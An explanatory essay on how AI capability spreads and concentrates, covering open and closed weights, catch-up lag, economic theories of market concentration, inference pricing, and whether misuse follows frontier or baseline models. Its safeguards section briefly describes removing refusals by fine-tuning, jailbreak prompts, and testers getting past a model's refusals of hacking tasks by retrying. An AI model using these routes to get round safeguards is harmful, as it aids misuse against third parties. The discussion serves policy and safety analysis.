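# Frontier and baseline AI capability: who can reach each, what each costs, and which one misuse follows

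## What it means for AI capability to spread and to concentrate

The capability of an AI model is what it can do: write a working program, find a security flaw, draft a contract, or produce a realistic photograph of an event that never happened. Frontier capability is what the strongest existing models can do at a given date, whether or not the public may use them. Baseline capability is what almost anyone can obtain at that date, cheaply and without proving their identity. Capability spreads when the baseline rises and concentrates when fewer people or organizations have access to frontier capability, and both can happen in the same year. In the model presented in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the developer with the largest budget reaches a new ability first and has advanced further by the time a smaller developer reaches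 it.

### Training, inference and the price of a token

Developers train a model by feeding an enormous quantity of text, images or sound into a network of numbers, called weights. An algorithm adjusts the weights each time the output is wrong. This first stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. A second stage uses worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers to make the model useful. The finished model is a file containing the weights. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

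Inference means running that finished file to answer a request. The cost depends on how much text goes in and comes out. Sellers charge per million tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Since late 2024, many of the strongest models have been "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. More working tends to improve the answer and always raises the bill, so buyers can now pay for some extra capability each time they use a model.

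Price per token is therefore a poor guide to what a job costs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reports both measures for the same models. At list prices, 100 million tokens of simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, a ratio of about 70 to 1. On tasks that both models solved every time, the ratio narrowed to 45 to 1 ($12.50 against $0.28), probably because V4-Pro used more tokens. By contrast, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, cost a little over half as much as Claude Opus 4.6 for the same number of tokens, but only two-fifths as much per solved task. Token use also changes between versions of a model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis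 (2026) found that Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor on the same nine tests, and scored higher.

### Open weights, closed weights and safeguards

A closed model stays on its developer's computers or those of a licensed host. Customers send requests and receive answers over the internet, but never hold the weights. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run privately and modify, even if they could not have made the model themselves. "Open source" implies more than this. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) notes that many releases described as open leave out the training data or the full code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

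Developers safeguard models against misuse by training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious patterns of use, and banning accounts. All of these safeguards except refusals depend on the developer running the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model at home without the filters, and nobody else sees what they type. The model still refuses harmful requests, but the user can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short bout of further training that changes a model's behaviour at little cost. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without fine-tuning, by trying again a few times.

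The safeguards on closed models also fail, since a cleverly worded prompt (a "jailbreak") can get past refusals and filters. But the developer can then fix the flaw, ban the user or withdraw the model, while nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied. Licence terms are a weak substitute for this control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. The permanence that worries regulators is also much of the appeal for honest users, who, as AISI points out, can keep their data in-house, adapt the model to a narrow job and count on it not to change or disappear.

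"Open-weight" and "baseline" mean different things. The baseline also includes cheap closed models, and the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than a household owns, so most people who use them rent them from hosting companies. But smaller models catch up. In *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

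The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December 2026 the strongest closed model on general sale was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the strongest model with downloadable weights was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. A closed model had reached Kimi's score about three months earlier. The laboratories may also have better models that they have not released.

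### What a benchmark index measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them, and an index combines several benchmarks into one number. The late 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the index as primarily a test of English text. The firm changes the tests between versions, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

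Epoch AI gets round this with a method from educational testing, where pupils who sat papers of different difficulty still need comparable marks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then estimates all of these together from the recorded results, using the equation

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Each benchmark also has a slope, which determines how much the expected score rises with each point of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model at 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems,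 the same five points raise the expected score only from 49% to 59%.

Neither index measures skill at crime. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness, and that models that excel on difficult benchmarks still fail at some basic tasks. An index is good for comparing the general strength of two models, but much less useful for predicting what a particular person could do with either.

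### Who can make it, who can pay for it, who may use it

When people say that AI is concentrating, they may be talking about who can make a frontier model. Few can, because each attempt costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Publishing a finished model's weights does not by itself enable anyone else to train the next one.

They may instead mean affordability. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. A customer who is free to buy the best model may therefore sensibly choose a lesser one.

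The spread or concentration of AI capability may also refer to who has permission to use a model. Some developers now sell one version of a model to the public and another to vetted customers. In the extreme case, a company keeps a model for its own staff.

Production, affordability and permission can spread or concentrate independently, as an invented example shows. In year one, six companies can train a frontier model, and anyone with a bank card can buy a day's work from the best one for $200. By year two, training has become so expensive that four companies have dropped out, but competition between the remaining two has cut the price of a day's work from the best model to $20. Production has concentrated while affordability has spread. In year three, a state-backed company becomes the third producer and the price stays at $20, but all three companies, worried about hacking, sell their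 newest model only to a hundred approved organisations. Production is now less concentrated than in year two, while permission is far more concentrated. An open-weight model that is free to download may also have matched the year-one frontier by then, but these figures would not include it.

### The lag and the level gap

The number of actors with access to frontier models doesn't show how far ahead those models put them. There are two ways to measure the distance between closed and open-weight models. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The level gap is the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on the same day. On a graph of score against date, the lag is the horizontal distance between the two curves and the level gap is the vertical distance.

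The speed of progress ties them together. Suppose the best open-weight model today scores what the best closed model scored L years ago, and the closed frontier climbs at a steady r points a year. Then

level gap = r × L

When the frontier advances faster, the same lag in time gives whoever holds it a larger advantage over open-weight developers. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports an average lag of four months for early 2026. That lag corresponds to a gap of 2 points at the slower pace and nearly 5 at the faster one. On the ARC-AGI curve, if the open-weight model should score 48%, its closed rival should score about 58% with the smaller gap and about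 71% with the larger one.

The formula fits real figures only roughly, because scores rise in steps and the lag depends on how close two scores must be to count as a match. Edwards and Emberson measured a level gap of 8 points over the same period. A rate of 14 points a year and a lag of four months would give about 5, but their lag lengthens to six months under a stricter rule for matching, which gives 7. Points on different indexes are also not interchangeable. For 1 September 2026, Mozilla puts the best open-weight model three points behind on the Artificial Analysis index and five behind on Epoch's.

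It is also uncertain how widely progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration on three. Those three lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can train models using automatic checks of their answers. The fourth, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it included only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed one. A constant time lag behind the frontier could therefore mean a capability gap that is widening in code but steady in skills that are harder to check.

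The lag sets the preparation time, which is how long defenders can use a frontier capability before it becomes available without safeguards. The level gap affects how much an attacker would gain today by getting into the strongest model instead of using a free one.

### Does misuse follow the baseline or the frontier?

One hypothesis is that harm follows baseline capability, because most offenders want something cheap, private and good enough, and the number of people who have a tool matters more than small improvements in its quality. If so, court files and company investigations should mostly show offenders using ordinary chatbots, older models and open-weight ones. Harm of a given kind should rise when the capability behind it becomes cheap or available without safeguards, some time after that capability first appears. Experiments should find little extra uplift from a better model, where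 uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. Restricting access to the strongest models should barely change total harm. If frontier progress stopped tomorrow, harm should keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models.

The rival hypothesis is that harm follows frontier capability. Serious misuse requires abilities that only the newest models have, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, and a few skilled offenders with early access do more damage than many offenders with free tools. If so, we would expect bad incidents to cluster soon after large advances in frontier models, and offenders to work hard to access closed models through stolen accounts, false credentials and jailbreaks. We would also expect people in experiments to do markedly better with this year's model than with last year's, and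 restrictions on the strongest models to postpone harm by roughly the lag between frontier and baseline capability.

Whether misuse depends on frontier or baseline capability may well vary by crime. A cloned voice for a telephone swindle has to fool one listener on a poor line, and extra quality beyond that point adds almost nothing. An intruder facing a defended network has no such ceiling on useful capability, because the defenders keep improving too. Where a ceiling exists, the frontier matters until the baseline reaches it, and after that the baseline matters. Much of the disagreement is about where the ceiling lies for a given crime and whether freely available models have already passed it.

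The hypotheses are hard to tell apart in practice. With a lag of a few months, an ability that is new in January can reach open-weight models by summer, so a rise in that year's crime figures is consistent with either hypothesis. The developer of a closed model can see what its customers do and report the misuse it catches, but nobody can do the same for an open-weight model on a private machine. Reported cases therefore probably overstate closed models' share of misuse, by an unknown amount. An offender's choice of an open-weight model is also ambiguous. It supports the baseline hypothesis if the offender found the model good enough, but not if they tried a stronger closed model first and ran into its safeguards.

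## Economic theory: why the same progress can spread capability and widen the lead

Whether the lag stays at a few months depends on how much more the leading developers spend than everyone else, and on who benefits when training becomes cheaper. Researchers who have modelled this broadly agree that more people can reach any fixed level of ability each year, but they disagree about whether the leaders' advantage will last.

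### The access effect and the performance effect

Training gets cheaper because chips deliver more calculations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* gives the example of a program that labels photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy. Training such a program cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

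Pilz, Heim and Brown write the process as a chain. A developer invests i dollars. Hardware turns the money into a compute budget b, the number of calculations the developer can afford, and algorithms turn that budget into performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so the whole curve of performance against investment shifts. The access effect is the horizontal size of this shift, or how much less a given performance costs than before, and the performance effect is the vertical size of the same shift, or how much more performance a given investment buys.

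Suppose a large company, a mid-sized firm and an individual each spend a fixed amount on training, and none of them can yet produce a model with some ability X. After one round of improvement, the large company can. After another, the mid-sized firm can too. Eventually the individual trains such a model at home, but by then the company and the firm have gone well beyond it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous abilities to arrive in the same order, usually reaching the biggest spenders first. Those developers will have some time to test for the abilities, warn governments and build defences, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. After that, more and more developers will be able to train models with the same abilities. But a specialised model can be dangerous without being expensive. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took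 about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A developer may also fail to notice what its model can do. And a head start may not help much in biology, where even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped to design.

The simple version assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone shares in efficiency gains, and that everyone trains their own model. In practice AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest developers, which have also stopped publishing many of their methods. Both changes widen the lead. Followers can narrow it by using a finished model whose weights have been published, or by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

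### How long a follower takes to catch up

A simplified calculation, offered only as an illustration, shows how a large disadvantage in resources can become a short delay. Effective compute is the number of calculations multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose a follower always has 1/R of the leader's effective compute, and both grow by a factor g each year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown R-fold. If that takes L years, then

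g^L = R, so L = ln R / ln g

Markus' Academy's *AI Scaling Laws and Market Structure* (2025), a summary of a talk by the economist Anton Korinek, puts yearly growth at 4x for training compute and 2.5x for algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows 10x a year (g = 10). At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute (R = 10) is 12 months behind, and one with a third (R = 3) is under six months behind.

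The growth rate is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If compute also grew fourfold a year, g would be 40 and the lag at R = 10 would fall to seven and a half months.

Faster progress for everyone shortens the lag but does not change the level gap. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that a tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. The level gap is therefore about 6.5 × ln R, or 15 points at R = 10 and 7 points at R = 3, whatever the value of g. With g at 10, the frontier should climb 15 points a year, which is reasonably close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured. The 8-point gap that Edwards and Emberson found between closed and open-weight models would correspond to an R of about 3.4 if open-weight developers had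 relied on their own training alone.

R can change over time. Suppose it starts at 10, and the leader's effective compute then grows tenfold a year while the follower's grows fivefold.

| Year | R | Lag behind the leader (months) | Level gap (ECI points) | Follower's gain since year 0 (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 19 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 19 | 24 | 21 |
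| 3 | 80 | 23 | 28 | 31 |

The follower improves by about ten points every year and still falls further behind. If it publishes its weights, the baseline rises quickly while the frontier pulls away. The lag in the table is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Preparation time is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, so it depends on the follower's slower growth. From year 0, it is ln 10 / ln 5 years, or about 17 months.

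R grows most obviously when the leader spends more. Better algorithms can also increase it, even when everyone knows them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training yields a 2.5-fold gain each year at frontier scale but only a 1.5-fold gain at small scale.

A skilled follower can offset a leader's higher spending by using compute more efficiently. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among smaller models, some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, and two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. A leader that spends thirty times as much as a follower, but uses its compute a tenth as efficiently, has an R of only 3. At the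 frontier, though, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to the amount of compute. Their compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates, and they excluded reasoning models, so the percentage may not describe the newest systems. Even so, the pattern suggests that skill does more to lower the cost of existing capabilities than to put a developer in the lead.

### The case for convergence

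A growing R matters less if each extra unit of compute buys less than the one before. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that this will eventually erase most of the leaders' advantage. Their "meek" developer spends $1,000 on training a model and never raises the budget. They measure performance by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human text, and use a standard formula for how loss falls with effective compute C:

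loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

The 1.7 is a floor, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Halving the part above it takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

In the model, better hardware multiplies every developer's effective compute by 1.4 a year, and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8. The leader and the meek developer both start by spending $1,000, but the leader multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year while the meek developer's stays fixed. The gap in loss between their AI systems starts at zero, widens for a little over three years, and then narrows as both approach the lowest possible loss. After ten years the leader has more than 300,000 times the meek developer's effective compute, but the loss gap is less than half its peak.

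Measured in time, however, the gap widens over the same ten years. By the lag formula, the meek developer falls almost six months further behind every year. It reaches each level of loss years late, but the levels are getting closer together.

People who only run models should see faster convergence. A user whose money goes ten times further can run a model ten times larger, and training a model of that size well takes about a hundred times the compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model overall with the best one priced between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The scores converged quickly. When they compared small and large models by number of weights, a rough stand-in for training compute, the results were inconclusive, with some signs of a constant or widening gap. The evidence for convergence is therefore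 stronger for people who rent models than for people who train them.

Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that the convergence argument extends to every kind of training, because it concerns models that imitate a fixed body of human text. Models that learn by trial and error, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that the text does not contain. A small difference in average loss can also accompany a large difference in ability, because only a small fraction of tokens depend on, say, doing arithmetic correctly. The argument is therefore weakest for programming and mathematics, where automatic checks make training by trial and error easy.

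### Why the measure of performance decides the answer

A year later, the same research group showed that whether two developers' scores converge depends on the measure. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially, their scores must eventually converge on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without a limit, scores generally converge only if they grow extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The length of task that a model can complete grows much faster than that.

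The same two models can therefore converge on one measure and diverge on another. Suppose a task consists of many independent steps, and a model must get every step right. If it errs on a fraction e of steps, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/e steps. Suppose a cheap model errs on 1% of steps and the best model on 0.1%. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the cheap model manages about 69 steps and the best one about 690. If both error rates then fall tenfold, the accuracy gap shrinks to less than a tenth of a percentage point, while the task lengths grow to about 690 and 6,900 steps. Customers who check the work every few steps will soon see no reason to pay for the better model, while those who want to hand over a whole project will see more reason to.

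In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the differences between chess programs no longer matter for beating people. But when two programs play each other, the stronger one still has the advantage.

Fogelson and colleagues apply the distinction to misuse. Some harm depends on crossing a fixed threshold, such as reliably helping someone reproduce a software flaw or guiding a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Developers with small budgets will eventually cross such a threshold. Other quantities may have no limit, such as how many targets an attacker can reach, how fast an attack proceeds, and how well it adapts to active defenders. Even on a measure with an upper limit, the gap typically widens before it narrows, so the leaders may hold a large advantage for years.

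### The case for concentration

Economists who expect the AI market to concentrate base their argument on costs rather than test scores. A developer pays once to train a model, then comparatively little to answer each request. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that this favours the company with the most customers, because it can spread the training cost across all of them. One model can also do work for many industries, from copy-editing to checking code.

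Spending on compute for frontier models has grown about threefold a year. If revenue grows more slowly, the market can support fewer frontier developers over time. Suppose the whole market earns $12 billion a year after running costs, and staying at the frontier costs each company $1 billion a year. The market can then support twelve companies. If earnings double every year while the cost of staying at the frontier triples, after two years the market earns $48 billion, each company needs $9 billion, and there is room for only five. Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, but they do not claim to know whether costs or expected profits will rise faster.

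Competition has so far been stronger than the theory first suggested. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an early version of the theory, predicted a highly concentrated market for the most advanced models. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's company xAI had reached third place in a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. The access effect alone could explain why so many laboratories matched a model that was by then 20 months old. Better evidence of competition at the frontier is how close the newest models were to each other. Based on users' votes, the top-ranked model would beat the fourth-ranked one, from a different company, only 57.7% of the time.

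Sales have also become less concentrated. Du (2026) tracked this in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. In the market for access to language models, the index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%. The four largest companies still held 81% of the market. Market shares also measure customers rather than capability, so they could even out while only two or three companies could still train the best model.

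Du also found that a model with 1% higher training costs tended to have a price only 0.43% higher. The estimate is imprecise and comes from 18 models, but it fits the fixed-cost argument. Developers seem to recover much of the cost of training through sales volume, which is hard for a company with few customers.

Money still matters after training. A rich developer can let a model work longer on one problem, but the returns diminish, both in benchmark scores and in the length of task the model can complete. A poorer rival can also make up for some missing training by letting its own model work longer. If the rich developer runs more copies instead, ten times the budget pays for about ten times as many separate tasks, and a follower with an equally good model cannot match that without equal money. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect this to help defenders, since a large company could search more software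 for flaws even if its model were no better than an attacker's.

AI may also widen the lead by speeding up its developers' own research. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the laboratory with the best internal model improves fastest and so pulls further ahead. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong such a loop must be for progress to accelerate by itself, without more staff or more chips. They multiply three quantities:

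- the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, which they put at about 1
- the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, which is the great unknown
- the number of ECI points gained for each unit rise in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product exceeds 1, which requires one more ECI point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

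Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them.

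A loop below the threshold can still enlarge a lead. At 9% the product is nearly 0.6, so a private 1% improvement in algorithms would eventually bring a further 0.6%, which would bring another 0.3% or so, and the total would settle at about 2.4%. Above the threshold, the additions would not shrink. In both cases, the leader pulls further ahead only if its rivals lack equally good tools. Competing researchers can use a company's best model if it is sold to everyone, but not if the company keeps it in-house.

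The loop could weaken because testing a research idea takes chips, some improvements help only in larger training runs, and the easy discoveries may run out. But the benefit per ECI point seems to be rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely to start in software, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. A company could then gain a large lead in programming, and perhaps in the kinds of hacking that depend on it, without a comparable lead elsewhere.

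### Which facts would favour each theory

Both theories predict falling prices for a fixed ability, so those falling prices do not settle the dispute. Scores approaching 100% do not settle it either, because they will converge whatever is happening on longer or harder tasks.

The convergence theory would gain support if cheap models kept closing in on the best ones on long, multi-step tasks, and if customers became unwilling to pay extra for the newest model. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue especially informative. If revenue stops keeping up with training budgets, the leaders cannot keep multiplying their spending, and R will stop growing.

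Evidence for concentration would include fewer companies within a few months of the frontier, a longer lag, or a rise towards 15% in the research benefit of an extra ECI point. A steady lag during faster progress would also count, because it would mean that the leader's advantage in resources, or in its skill at using them, was growing. For example, a four-month lag corresponds to an R of 2.2 if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 3.4 if it grows fortyfold.

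We can't tell from either theory alone whether misuse will follow the baseline or the frontier, because that also depends on whether the crime has a ceiling beyond which more capability doesn't help. If there is no ceiling because the defender also uses AI, an attacker with a free model could become less dangerous even as that model improves, provided the defender has access to a better one and uses it.

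## Prices: what a fixed level of text quality costs, and what the best costs

Both theories predict that a fixed level of ability will get cheaper, but not how fast. The speed determines how soon someone with little money can use what takes a large budget today. The price of the newest model has followed a very different path since 2023 from the price of a fixed level of ability.

### The price of a fixed level

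The best-known measurement is Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Epoch AI chose a benchmark and a score to match, such as GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through models in order of release and kept each one that reached the score at a lower price than any before it. It gave each model a single price by averaging input and output prices in a ratio of three to one, so GPT-4's launch prices of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens became $37.50. To estimate the yearly rate of decline, it fitted a straight line to the logarithm of price over time and used the slope.

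The lowest price for matching GPT-4's score on the science questions fell from $37.50 in March 2023 to $15 that November, 50 cents in March 2024, 13 cents in May and 12 cents in December. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone imply a fall of about 26-fold a year. Almost all of the drop came in the first 14 months.

Across six benchmarks and a range of score levels, the price of reaching a given score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold figure is extrapolated from four models released within seven months. Over that time, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same science questions fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold, which would be roughly 900-fold over a full year at the same pace. Epoch AI doubted that the fastest declines would last, since they had all started after January 2024. It also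 warned that some developers may have trained on benchmark questions, which would make cheap models look better than they are.

The study left out reasoning models, and later estimates of the price decline that include them are much lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year on science questions and competition mathematics. The central estimate for a software repair test was similar, but with 13 data points the plausible range ran from a rise of almost half to a 32-fold fall.

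The rate also depended on the level, with the cost falling 31-fold a year in the highest band of science scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. The cost of a new ability therefore falls quickly at first and then more slowly, just as the decline for GPT-4's level slowed after May 2024.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in price to better algorithms. They considered only open-weight models, whose hosts compete too hard to charge much above cost, and removed the effect of cheaper chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that this estimate uses only two benchmarks and a few open models over a short period.

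Epoch AI has since revised its view in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which puts the decline at "very roughly" five- to tenfold a year and describes the earlier study as less than ideal evidence. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. The decline could slow if models below a certain size can't do agentic work, which means carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a figure of 13-fold a year in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

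If prices fall five- to 13-fold a year, a job that costs $100 today would cost between $8 and $20 in a year, and between 60 cents and $4 in two.

### The price of the best model

Prices for top models have fallen, risen and fallen again. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens for models that led the market or their developer's range. The last column gives the same three-to-one average.

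| On sale | Model | Input | Output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 | 60 | 37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 30 | 15.00 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | 15 | 7.50 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 75 | 150 | 93.75 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5 | 30 | 11.25 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 10 | 50 | 20.00 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 16.00 |

More than three and a half years after GPT-4, Fable 5.2's average price is 57% lower than GPT-4's. The price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell by more than 99% in under two years.

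Developers' price lists in 2026 only partly match the common description that they held or raised flagship prices and cut the cheaper tiers. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that by May OpenAI's flagship price had fallen and then risen again. Google had raised prices across its range, including its budget Flash models.

In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 and $50, double the $5 and $25 it charged for Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 kept the same base price in September. In November, Anthropic cut that price by a fifth, to the $8 and $40 now listed in its *Claude Fable 5.2*. The price of the cheaper Opus line also fell by a fifth, to $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work.

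Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's restricted model, costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but Anthropic reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted users in cybersecurity and the life sciences, so vetting rather than price keeps the public from using it.

Developers of closed models rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such cut in their data. The savings come from new models that match old ones at a lower price, so customers have to switch models to benefit.

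Du estimated price trends separately for three tiers, using 62 price records from 2020 to 2026. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship prices showed no steady decline, and time explained only 3% of their variation. Even economy-tier prices fell less than twofold a year, far more slowly than the estimates for a fixed level of ability. Both can be true because today's economy model is much better than the economy model of two years ago.

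The tiers call for some caution, though. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so any model whose price falls to $5 or less drops out of the category. GPT-4 appears both as an example of a flagship and as the start of the middle tier's price decline.

Prices vary widely between models at any one time. Among 318 models on sale through one marketplace in March 2026, input prices ran from one cent to $150 per million tokens, with a median of 27 cents. Fable 5.2's input price is about 30 times that median. Part of the spread came from reasoning models, which Du calculates cost 31.5 times as much as other models on average. They cost 83 times as much in the third quarter of 2024, half as much in early 2025, when DeepSeek launched R1 at 55 cents, and 23 times as much one quarter later.

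DeepSeek charged far less for R1 than the $15 that OpenAI charged for o1. Du concludes from this that the premium reflects market power rather than cost, but R1's price is weak evidence of what o1 cost to run, because the two companies built different models. It does show that a rival can undercut a new type of model within months, and that a developer with something better can charge a high price again soon afterwards.

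### From the price of a token to the cost of a job

A chatbot query might use 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. That cost 6 cents with GPT-4 in 2023 and costs under 3 cents with Fable 5.2. Much of what people now buy is agentic work, in which the model plans, uses a tool, reads the result and repeats. At each step, it rereads everything that came before. The cloud company DoiT cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a simple chatbot query.

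DoiT also describes a typical coding session of 50 turns, with about a million input tokens and 40,000 output tokens. At Fable 5.2's standard prices, the input costs $8.00 and the output $1.60, for a total of $9.60. Developers charge less for input that the model has already processed and stored, and Anthropic's price for it is 20 cents per million tokens. If nine-tenths of the session's input is stored text, that part costs 18 cents, the new input costs $1.00 at the rate for storing it, and the output still costs $1.60, for a total of $2.78. Even with the discount, the session costs about a hundred times as much as the single question.

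Two models with the same price per token can also differ in cost per task. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40% more per task than Opus 4.6 at identical rates. A model with a higher price per token can even cost less per task. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a program change is good enough to accept into a real project, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but it needed its maximum setting to get nearly the same score, and averaged $12.82 a task. Franzen, who took these figures from Anthropic's documentation, adds that Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than it did one setting down. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues that cost per task determines how developers price their models.

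Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model through a benchmark rose between threefold and 18-fold a year up to November 2025, even as tokens got cheaper. If a token costs a tenth as much but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, the answer costs ten times as much. When they held the cost of the test constant, about half of the measured progress on the science questions disappeared, though the effect was much smaller on mathematics and software repair. They warn that if the trend continues, access to the best models may concentrate among users with large budgets.

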